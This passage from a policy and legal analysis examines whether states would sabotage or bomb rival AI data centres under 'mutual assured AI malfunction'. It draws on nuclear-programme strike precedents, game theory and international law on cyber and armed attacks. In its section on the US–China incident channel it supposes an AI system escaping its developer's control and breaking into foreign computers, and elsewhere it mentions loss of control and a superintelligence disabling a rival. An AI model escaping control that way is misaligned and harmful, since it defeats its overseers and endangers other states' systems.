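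Hendrycks and Khoja assume that leaders will understand the danger in time. They say that many American national security analysts already know the argument, that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert, and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres. That is plausible, but preparing options is routine, whereas a strike on a nuclear power would need a decision by the head of government, who may not be persuaded by an analyst's warning.

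Wildeford and Delaney, by contrast, think a government would risk war only if it were highly confident that AI would bring domination. They add that the world currently regards training AI models as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such attitudes change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney accepts the comparison but doubts that attitudes would necessarily change in time. He thinks a Chinese government with good strategic reasons to attack might still find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to do so.

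*Against racing to AGI* points out that, for the threat to deter, the rival must see the project as intolerable and the developer's government must believe that it does. If Beijing finds an American project intolerable and Washington doesn't know it, the United States carries on in good faith and the attack comes as a surprise.

MIRI notes that deep uncertainty could make leaders cautious about a gamble whose odds nobody knows, or reckless enough to assume the worst about their rival and act first.

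### How states have treated nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. Like frontier AI, a nuclear programme depends on expensive sites, has civilian uses and may give its owner a weapon that others fear.

| Target | What happened | Could the target have answered with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| **China, 1963–64** | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | No |
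| **China, 1969** | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack but did not carry it out | Yes, with a small arsenal |
| **Iraq, 1981** | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No |
| **Syria, 2007** | Israel bombed a reactor that was nearly complete | No |
| **Iran, June 2025** | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | No |

President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers discussed China's nuclear programme on 15 September 1964, a month before its first test. A memorandum by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, records that they opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone and preferred to let the test take place. But if the two countries began fighting for some other reason, the advisers would look closely at attacking the nuclear sites. Delaney similarly argues that a Chinese attack on AI data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries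 were already fighting over Taiwan.

In 1969, after deadly clashes on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, and they agreed to border talks, but they kept their nuclear programme. The episode suggests that a nuclear-armed state may believe a threat against its homeland and still refuse to give up the project its rival fears.

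Uncertainty about a project's purpose can affect the decision to attack, as it did in Syria. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that American intelligence agencies were confident that the Syrian site was a reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He therefore declined to bomb it. Israel bombed it and did not publicly admit it for more than ten years. This silence made it easier for Syria, which denied that the building was a reactor, not to retaliate. An attacker could hardly expect the same restraint after a missile strike on a large American data centre campus, because customers, journalists and satellite companies would notice the destruction.

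Iran retaliated in June 2025 by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, others at an American air base in Qatar. The fighting stopped after 12 days, but by the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested statistically which conditions made this more likely. A state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two states had fought violently before, if the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged.

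Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Governments would accept substantial harm if they thought a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier violent conflict. They used the original data and code, so the rerun confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

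The study supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that fear can outweigh the harm a state expects to suffer for attacking. But none of the targets it covers had nuclear weapons, and neither did those in the more than a dozen cases since 1941 that Fuhrmann counts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Leaders who were not deterred by the prospect of Iraqi or Syrian retaliation might think very differently about an American or Chinese response.

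Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every attack on its soil. India and Pakistan bombed each other for four days in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones hit data centres deep inside Russia in October 2026. Nobody used nuclear weapons in either case, so a limited strike on a nuclear power need not lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and India and Pakistan had a long history of armed clashes and some experience of ending them. The United States and China have never bombed each other's territory, so neither knows what the other would consider a limited strike.

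### What the strikes achieved

Osirak is the best-documented case of a strike that partly backfired. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

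Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the effort, and that by 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning its material into a weapon. In 1991 an American-led coalition went to war over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and bombed the nuclear complex again. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, he might have obtained the bomb that Israel had meant to stop him from getting. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls such an outcome the preventive war paradox, in which a successful military operation leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

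The strike made Iraq try much harder to build a bomb, even though it closed off one way of doing so. It is less certain whether Iraq got closer to a bomb than it would have without the strike, because Saddam might have started a weapons programme later for other reasons.

The other cases are harder to interpret. *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), an opinion article, argues that the 2007 strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them. Syria is not known to have built another reactor, but the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult. Written four days into Israel's campaign against Iran, the article also predicts that the attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable.

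*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief, concludes that a precise strike may halt a nuclear programme for a time, but that a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may then intensify its efforts. The programme may also continue in secret, leaving the attacker with a false sense of security.

American and Chinese AI companies are much further along than Iraq's nuclear scientists were in 1981. A strike on one of them could give its government a reason to take over the company's work, fund it more generously and keep it secret. A company that had been selling ordinary AI services might then become part of a military programme, and the attacker would have helped to create the bid for dominance it feared.

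The attacker might still count a few years' delay as a success. Ten years passed between the two bombings of Iraq's nuclear complex. In a similar period, an AI race could change completely, or the rivals could agree on limits. But a strike that delayed the project by only a few months would provoke the same reaction and leave little time for either.

### Why each side might strike early

If an attack would become harder later, B has a reason to strike before it is sure of the danger. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A's project is dangerous. A dangerous project that succeeded would do B 100 units of harm, and a strike would do B 25, including the risk of war. If B waits six months, it will know whether the project is dangerous.

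| Chance that a strike in six months would work | Value to B of striking now | Value to B of waiting | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, the same as now | 7 | 22 | Waits |
| 20%, because A has hardened or hidden the project | 7 | 0 | Strikes now |

In the second row, B attacks although it thinks the project is probably harmless, because by the time it knew the truth, a strike would no longer be worthwhile. B's fear of a dominating AI system is the same in both rows, so only this time limit makes it rush.

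In the extreme case, Mazarr argues, a state that reached superintelligence could prevent its rival from attacking, so a rival that intended to strike would have to do so before then. He and his RAND colleagues expected each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A would also know about this pressure, and might speed up its project to get through the dangerous period, or attack first for fear of being attacked. Schelling called the latter problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

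Delaney notes that the victim of a strike may also see it as more serious than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. If the data centre also processed military intelligence, commanders might think the attacker was starting to blind them before a wider attack. *Against racing to AGI* adds that AI may make nuclear forces nervous even if nobody attacks a data centre. Better analysis of intelligence could help a state find its rival's submarines and missiles, and the rival might move towards hair-trigger alert if it merely believed this had happened.

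Leaders may also lose track of what their own side is doing. *Against racing to AGI* borrows a line from accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". On the most dangerous day of that crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. A hacking unit that had not heard about a pause in a sabotage campaign could cause a similar incident.

Retaliation in kind might not keep the exchange limited, because the two countries could disagree about what counts as equal. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. If China destroyed Colossus 2, the United States would have to destroy about 14 sites the size of Horinger to match the loss chip for chip. China would see that as 14 attacks in response to one, even if the United States called it proportionate.

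RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do best by cooperating but each has an incentive to defect. In the single-round version, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all strengthen the incentive to compete and make the situation less stable.

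Game-theory results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. *Against racing to AGI* begins with a prisoner's dilemma about whether to race, then lowers the value of racing to reflect the dangers of rushed development and doubts about the value of winning. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is no longer always the better choice, so a government's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

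### What strong cyber defences would change

*Against racing to AGI* warns that good security could leave missiles as the only threat. It suggests that AI systems might find and fix flaws in a developer's software faster than foreign hackers could exploit them, and that better surveillance might keep saboteurs away from its data centres. Trouble could start as soon as one frightened government could no longer use hacking and sabotage, or found that they did too little damage.

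This warning is hard to reconcile with the doubts about credibility. If no government would fire missiles at a nuclear power's data centres, strong cyber defences would end the threat, and the AI race would continue without a war over it. The danger is greatest if the state developing the AI is convinced that its rival would never fire, while the rival is desperate enough to do so. Nobody has tested whether a rival would fire, so the developer's government could not know in advance whether better security had removed the threat or left only its most dangerous form, a missile strike.

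The risk of war under MAIM also has to be compared with the risk under the alternatives. *Against racing to AGI* says that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear escalation too, and does not claim to know which path is worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high under MAIM's mutual threats of sabotage and medium if governments leave AI companies mostly alone. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as medium in the first case and high in the second. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt.

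### Data centres in third countries

A state could avoid hitting its rival's homeland by attacking a site that the rival's companies use elsewhere. For example, OpenAI is expected to use part of the Stargate campus in the UAE. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain show that a state may attack an American company's property in a third country to hurt the United States, at least during a war.

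Attacking a data centre outside the rival's own territory might carry less risk of nuclear retaliation, which would make the threat easier to believe. How much less depends on the host country. Some hosts, such as Norway and the United Kingdom, belong to NATO, whose treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, though each ally decides for itself how to help. The UAE is outside NATO, but American troops are stationed at the air base beside Stargate UAE. An attack that killed them could draw the United States into a conflict, as an attack on the Berlin garrison could have.

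Attacking a data centre in a third country would also achieve less than attacking one in the rival's own territory. An American developer that lost a site abroad could move the work to a larger one at home. The attacker would gain more if the rival had put its most advanced project in the third country, but the risk of attack would be a good reason not to put it there.

The same question arises for China, whose technology companies have rented computing power in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. An American strike there would hit a country outside the rivalry. Washington would have milder ways to stop a project that ran on American-designed chips, such as cutting off further supplies or pressing the host to shut the site down. China has less control over the supply of advanced chips, but it could threaten to restrict trade with a country that hosted an American project.

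The host would bear most of the damage but have no say over the project or the red line. It might therefore demand inspections, insist on protection or refuse to house the most sensitive work. The UAE's reported plan to spread its campus across several sites shows that a host can also reduce the danger on its own.

### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

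A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could help most with accidents and misread signals. If an AI system escaped its American developer's control and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake this for a cyberattack by the US government. A prompt explanation, with technical evidence, could prevent retaliation. Either side could also ask about a sudden failure at one of its data centres before blaming the other.

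This kind of warning system works only if both governments use it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that had secretly sabotaged a data centre would also have little reason to tell the truth if the other side called.

The channel cannot show whether a project is a bid for dominance, because a government would give the same reassurance either way. The dialogue could take up the harder questions, such as which AI activities each country would not tolerate. It could also consider Mazarr's proposal that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks they trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, but sees the promises as a base for further measures.

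## The peacetime rules against attacking another state's infrastructure

The United States and China have in a sense already made the promise Mazarr wants from them. Both belong to the United Nations, and Article 2(4) of its Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. The rule protects a company's data centre as well as an army barracks, whatever weapon the attacker uses.

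A missile strike on an AI data centre in peacetime would therefore be unlawful unless the state concerned consented, the Security Council authorised force, or the attacker was acting in self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and requires the defending state to report its actions to the Security Council immediately. Customary law also requires force used in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate.

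Self-defence does not include punishment. The International Court of Justice (1996) noted in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful". If China sabotaged an American training run and the United States bombed the Horinger data centres a month later as punishment, the bombing would be unlawful even if the sabotage was too.

### Whether announcing the threat would break the law

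The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The Court's answer included a rule that applies to all weapons, which is that if using force would be illegal in a given case, threatening to use it is also illegal. Its examples included threatening a state to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". No government told the Court that a state could lawfully threaten force that it could not lawfully use, not even those that defended nuclear deterrence.

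A government that announced it would bomb any data centre where a rival began an intelligence recursion would be threatening a peacetime attack to make another state abandon a technology. Unless the attack itself would be lawful self-defence, the announcement would breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter as soon as the government made it, even if the rival complied and no attack followed. The Charter therefore prohibits some threats that would keep the peace, which is the test supporters of deterrence tend to apply.

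Whether a state makes an illegal threat depends largely on what its government says. Merely owning missiles that can reach a data centre does not break the rule. A state may also warn that it will answer an armed attack, including one carried out by AI, with necessary and proportionate force. MAIM is not itself an illegal threat, because private citizens proposed it and the Charter binds states. A minister who said only that "all options remain open" would be hard to accuse of making an illegal threat. Government lawyers would therefore probably favour vague wording, although a vague red line deters less well once a project is under way.

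Advisory opinions are not binding, though they carry great authority, and states rarely pursue one another over illegal threats. The Court also could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A supporter of MAIM might try to rely on this, but the Court was considering which weapons a state may use when it already has a right to defend itself. It did not say that fear for survival creates that right.

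### The best legal case for a preventive strike

Critics at RAND called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes a bid for AI dominance better, and that threatening to sabotage such a bid can be "proportionate and justifiable". They are writing about strategy and call the bid an "act of war", but the UN Charter's test for self-defence is an armed attack. A lawyer defending a strike would have to show that the bid met that test or was about to.

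In Reader Supported News' *Israel's Attacks on Iran Amount to Crime of Aggression, Legal Scholars Say*, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic describes three positions on when a state may use force in self-defence. Some lawyers allow it only after an attack has occurred, others also allow it against an imminent attack, and a few allow it against threats that may arise later. Milanovic says most international lawyers regard the third position, preventive self-defence, as "legally untenable".

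The traditional test of imminence comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An attack on an AI project still in training could not meet that standard.

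A defender of the strike would therefore argue for a looser meaning of "imminent". The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* describes one that lawyers developed for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Under this reading, if waiting for an attack could be catastrophic, a state may use force in the "last window of opportunity" to prevent it. A treatise quoted in the journal *JUSTICE* similarly argues that no state has to wait for a first attack that may destroy its ability to resist.

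The following imaginary case is about as favourable to the attacker as possible. State B has good evidence that state A has begun a recursion that will finish within three months. The resulting system could disable B's nuclear forces without warning. A's leaders have said they intend to overthrow B's government, and they have refused talks and inspections. B strikes one campus at night, after warning the staff to leave.

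B would first have to show that the strike was necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would work. It would have to explain why it could not copy the model, block A's supply of chips, quietly disrupt the project by hacking or take the matter to the Security Council. The strike would also have to be effective. If A had saved the model elsewhere and lost only two months of a six-month lead, B would find it hard to call the attack a necessary defence.

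Proportionality is easier to argue if B wrecks only one campus, because that is a small harm compared with the end of B's independence. But delaying A for longer would require attacks on nearly all of A's chips, including many at sites that also serve banks and hospitals. Attacking more sites would make B's defence more effective but harder to justify as proportionate.

Imminence is the hardest test to meet. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, even the last-chance theory requires that the opponent has irrevocably committed itself to attacking once it has the capability, and that the strike is the last feasible opportunity to prevent the attack. The start of a recursion might meet the second condition. To meet the first, B would need proof that A had decided to attack with a system it had not yet built. B has something close to that proof in the imaginary case, but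 a real AI company would say that it was building a product, and its government might have made no plan.

*The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) argues that the last-chance theory is not the law and should not become it. One danger is that states could use the test to justify stopping a technology rather than an attack. According to Just Security, Israel told the Security Council in 2025 that it had acted in the last window to prevent Iran "from acquiring nuclear weapons". Just Security replied that no armed attack by Iran was imminent. A state may acquire a weapon and never attack with it, and this is even more true of a general-purpose technology such as AI.

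Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which rules out self-defence. They think some cyber operations against the same programme would still be lawful.

Even an openly military AI project would not be illegal in itself. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that, under international law, only rules that a state has accepted can limit its armaments. If building a powerful technology counted as an armed attack, the United States and China could each already claim a right to bomb the other.

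A looser test would also allow more strikes made out of fear. In the earlier illustration, a sufficiently frightened government gained from striking when it was only 8% sure of the danger. Requiring proof that the rival has decided to attack would rule out strikes on such weak evidence. But a state might then correctly foresee a disaster and have no legal right to bomb the project that would cause it.

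### Osirak as a test

The Security Council has ruled on a similar argument. After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Israel said that it had acted in self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. It also made what amounted to a last-chance argument, saying that it had to act before the reactor began operating because bombing it later could have spread radiation.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". It recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop technology for peaceful purposes, and Iraq's entitlement to redress. All 15 Council members, including the United States, voted for it. The resolution imposed no sanctions and set no sum for compensation.

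An AI developer could rely on most of this reasoning. AI has more civilian uses than a reactor, and no general treaty restricts who may build the most capable models. But the Council also stressed that Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and accepted international inspections, which it had passed. An AI company has no comparable inspection to cite, so an attacker could argue that the rival deserved less benefit of the doubt than Iraq. However, a state does nothing unlawful by refusing inspections that no treaty requires.

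Governments were less united in 2025. Just Security reports that after Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June, the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. If enough states accepted preventive attacks as lawful, customary law could change. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the later campaign but acknowledges that a "large segment" of international legal academics disagrees.

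Many of these defences, however, do not depend on a right to preventive war. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* bases the American case on the collective self-defence of Israel and on an armed conflict already under way. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also places Israel's attack within an ongoing conflict, but adds that the attack would have been lawful even without one, because it was the last feasible opportunity to act. The United States and China are not at war, so a government attacking an AI project would have only the last-opportunity argument, which is the weaker one.

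### Permission from the Security Council or by treaty

The Security Council could lawfully authorise an attack if it found that an AI project threatened international peace. The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto such a decision, so the Council could not act against the two leading AI powers. It might act against a state that none of the five wished to protect, as in Yudkowsky's example of an unmonitored North Korean data centre.

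States could also agree to enforcement in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power and permit "Protective Actions", including airstrikes as a last resort. It would treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so that states would not have to prove intent.

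The members' consent would give an airstrike on one of them a better legal basis than MAIM has, though the state under attack could claim to have withdrawn its consent. Countries that never joined would not have consented at all. The draft commits members not to impede "reasonable measures" against such countries, but members cannot waive another state's protection under the UN Charter, which prevails over conflicting treaties. Bombing a non-member would still be legal only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

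### Four thresholds for cyber operations

The law is less clear on cyber operations, because many do no physical damage. Lawyers assess them against four thresholds of increasing seriousness.

The lowest threshold for a violation is a breach of sovereignty, meaning interference with a state's authority over its own territory. States disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. The United Kingdom has said since 2018 that it is not. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack on French systems could breach its sovereignty. The African Union took a stricter view in 2024, that a state acts unlawfully just by entering another's computer systems without permission. Germany accepts the rule but would not count minor effects as a breach.

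Unlawful intervention requires coercion over something that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. Corn and Jensen stress that the intended result matters more than who owns the affected data. Corrupting data to dictate China's choices could be coercive, even if a private company owned the data.

A cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. A state may act in self-defence only against an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice limits to the gravest uses of force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

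Few cases have tested these thresholds, so the placements below are judgements rather than settled law.

| Operation | Breach of sovereignty | Unlawful intervention | Use of force | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying a model** | Disputed | Unlikely | No | No |
| **Spoiling a training run** | Probably, for states that accept the rule | Possible | Unlikely | No |
| **Disabling a site for a week** | Yes, for states that accept the rule | Likely if meant to change policy | Possible if the effects are severe | Unlikely |
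| **Causing a fire** | Yes, for states that accept the rule | Likely if meant to change policy | Likely | Depends on the scale of the harm |

Copying a model is espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit, although the spies may break domestic law. Spoiling a training run could cost the developer a lot of money without damaging any chips. Corn and Jensen think corrupting training data would probably not be a use of force.

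A week's outage might or might not count as a use of force, depending on what the data centre was used for. At a site used only for training, the main harm would be delay, but if the site also handled emergency calls, people could die. A fire that destroyed a server hall would probably be a use of force even if nobody was hurt. The United States could then claim a right to respond with weapons, while other governments might think the damage too small for that. A saboteur who meant only to shut down the cooling could accidentally cause such a fire, and the legal consequences would follow from the fire.

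The same operation may also become less lawful when a state uses it to deter. If B secretly spoils a training run, A loses time but B has not demanded anything, so on a narrow reading there is no coercion. The coercion is obvious if B tells A that the sabotage will continue until the project stops. MAIM calls for such signals because a rival cannot respond to a warning it doesn't recognise.

Corn and Jensen conclude that no rule prohibits cyber sabotage as such, and that carefully designed operations could lawfully impede China's AI programme. Governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule would consider fewer of these operations lawful. The sabotage easiest to defend legally is also covert and limited, so it has little deterrent value.

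### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's wrong. It must aim to make the wrongdoer comply rather than to punish it, must be proportionate, and may not involve force. The state must normally first call on the wrongdoer to stop, and must end the countermeasure once the wrongdoer stops.

B could not usually justify sabotage this way, because A does nothing unlawful by building AI. Corn and Jensen agree that AI research would not normally be a prohibited intervention against another state. But if A broke a treaty that limited AI, B might lawfully respond to the breach by disrupting the forbidden training run with a cyber operation that did not amount to a use of force.

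Without such a treaty, countermeasures mostly help the victim of sabotage. If state B unlawfully spoiled state A's training run, A could disable the servers B was using for the sabotage. A would have to identify B correctly, because a countermeasure against an innocent state is itself unlawful.

B might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea does not require A to have broken the law or to have hostile intentions, so B could invoke it out of fear that A will lose control of its AI. It is also more flexible about time, since the International Court of Justice said in 1997 that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. But experts disagree about whether advanced AI would escape control at all, so B could hardly prove that the peril was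 certain. Necessity also cannot excuse a use of force, so it could not justify a missile strike.

### The voluntary norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments agreed on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and 2025, and in 2025 they also agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

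The norm has several gaps:

- It is voluntary, and it refers back to international law, so a state that considers its sabotage lawful can also claim to respect the norm.
- It does not cover espionage that leaves the infrastructure working.
- It concerns intentional damage, so a saboteur may say that a wider outage was an accident.
- It does not cover missiles or drones, for which states must look to the Charter and the law of armed conflict.

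The norm also protects only critical infrastructure, and each state decides what that includes. The United Kingdom designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. European Union law lists data-centre providers among the digital services that need strong cybersecurity. The American list of 16 critical sectors, restated in 2024, included information technology and communications but had no separate entry for data centres. China's 2021 rules cover important networks and systems in sectors such as communications, energy and finance, and whether a data centre qualifies depends on what it supports.

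Calls to treat data centres as critical infrastructure grew louder after Iran hit Amazon's sites, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a March commentary from the Royal United Services Institute. In *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, Abuwasel (2026) wrote that governments now urgently had to reclassify commercial data centres into the same category as power plants and oil fields.

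A critical infrastructure label would not settle whether the norm protects a site used only to train AI. The norm concerns services to the public, and a model still in training provides none. An attacker could say it had interrupted a research project. The developer's government could answer that it had designated the whole site, and that its economy depended on the company's AI. The case for protecting a campus that also served hospitals or banks would be much stronger.

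No court or inspection body enforces the norm. A victim state can publicly name the state it holds responsible, expel its diplomats or impose sanctions, generally without having to prove a legal wrong. If the operation also broke a binding rule, the victim can demand compensation and take countermeasures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The detailed policy would be largely classified, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. Threatening sanctions does not breach the UN Charter's ban on threatening force, so the United States could do it openly.

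*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests using the Global Mechanism to discuss how to protect infrastructure and data that serve both civilians and armed forces. States could agree there that large data centres are critical infrastructure, or that the norm covers AI training. Neither step would need a new treaty, but a government would have to decide whether to give up a sabotage option it might want later.

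## When a data centre may be attacked in war

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a state may attack an enemy's data centre depends on what the data centre contributes to the fighting. Listing it as critical infrastructure does not by itself protect it. The rules bind the aggressor and the victim equally, so a data centre that runs military software for a country defending itself may be a lawful target for the invader.

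The central test is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties, while the United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the test binds all six because it is also customary law. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre's online legal guide, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the test customary in every kind of armed conflict. It adds that the targeting rules cover cyber operations as well as physical ones.

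### The two-part test and its limits

In war, every object is either civilian or a military objective. A data centre is a military objective only if both of these are true:

1. It makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling all or part of it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

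"Nature" covers things made for war, such as an army's command bunker and the servers inside it. "Location" might cover a data centre inside a secure military area, an example from *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, a commentary by Moffet and Travers, legal scholars at Queen's University Belfast. Most data centres are ordinary commercial buildings, so their status usually depends on whether the armed forces are using them now ("use") or will use them later ("purpose").

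Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, specialists in the law of armed conflict, apply the test to data centres in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (March 2026). They think the first part is fairly easy to meet, although the contribution must be real rather than speculative. The second part excludes more attacks, because the commander needs enough information to expect a concrete advantage. If an army has already moved its work to another site, destroying the building it left would bring no advantage.

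An attacker in doubt about whether a data centre is a military target must treat it as civilian. No treaty defines how much doubt triggers this rule. Klonowska and Schmitt describe a scale from speculation to certainty. They say how sure a commander must be depends on factors including the value of the attack's intended effect, the chance of achieving it, and the harm to civilians if the commander is wrong.

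Even a military objective cannot always be attacked lawfully. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. There is no formula for comparing the two. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, such as checking the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and warning civilians when circumstances allow.

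### Military software, and banks and shops

Suppose states A and B are at war, and one of A's data centres runs software that picks targets for A's artillery. The data centre is a military objective because its present use contributes to military action and disabling it would probably slow the artillery. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces identify, locate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, which suggests how large such a contribution could be.

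If A had a backup site in another city that could run the same software within an hour, destroying the first site would achieve little. Klonowska and Schmitt think that stored military data remains a lawful target even when copies exist elsewhere, but that the small advantage of destroying it justifies less civilian harm. The same reasoning should apply to software. If A could quickly replace a server hall, B might lawfully bomb it if it were remote, but not if it were beneath a block of flats.

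A second data centre serves only banks and shops. It does not contribute to military action, so B may not attack it, however much the attack would hurt A's economy or alarm its people.

A real bank can be harder to classify. On 11 March 2026 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to an article published by Georgia Tech. State ownership doesn't make a bank a military objective. Bank Sepah has long had ties to Iran's armed forces, so the attacker could argue that the site handled military payments, but would also have to show how interrupting those payments would affect the fighting. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two other data centres in Tehran on 5 March. They had too little information to judge those attacks but thought the bombing might have been indiscriminate.

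### A frontier model with no present military use

A third data centre is training a frontier model for a private company, and A's armed forces do not use the site. This case matters most for MAIM. B may fear that the finished model will let A win the war, but the site can be a military objective only if its "purpose" is military.

Klonowska and Schmitt would require the armed forces to be almost certain to use the site in future. For Moffet and Travers, a site might qualify if its owner had an explicit contract to host military AI there. B would therefore need evidence of a plan for military use of this particular data centre. It is not enough that any army would want a powerful model, because any army would also want new engines, batteries or medicines.

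B could argue that the site is more like an arms factory. A tank factory is a military objective even though its tanks will fight elsewhere, so a data centre producing a military model might be one too. This argument is strong if A's army has ordered the model. Klonowska and Schmitt accept that training or updating a military AI system can make a data centre a lawful target. The argument is much weaker if the company is training a general-purpose model and has not decided who may use it.

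Klonowska and Schmitt say that a data centre does not remain a lawful target merely because a military model was once trained there. Suppose a company trains a model for A's army from April to June, and the army then runs it at a different site. B could probably attack the training site lawfully during those months. From July it would have to attack the site running the model instead, unless the training site was still updating the model or about to train its successor.

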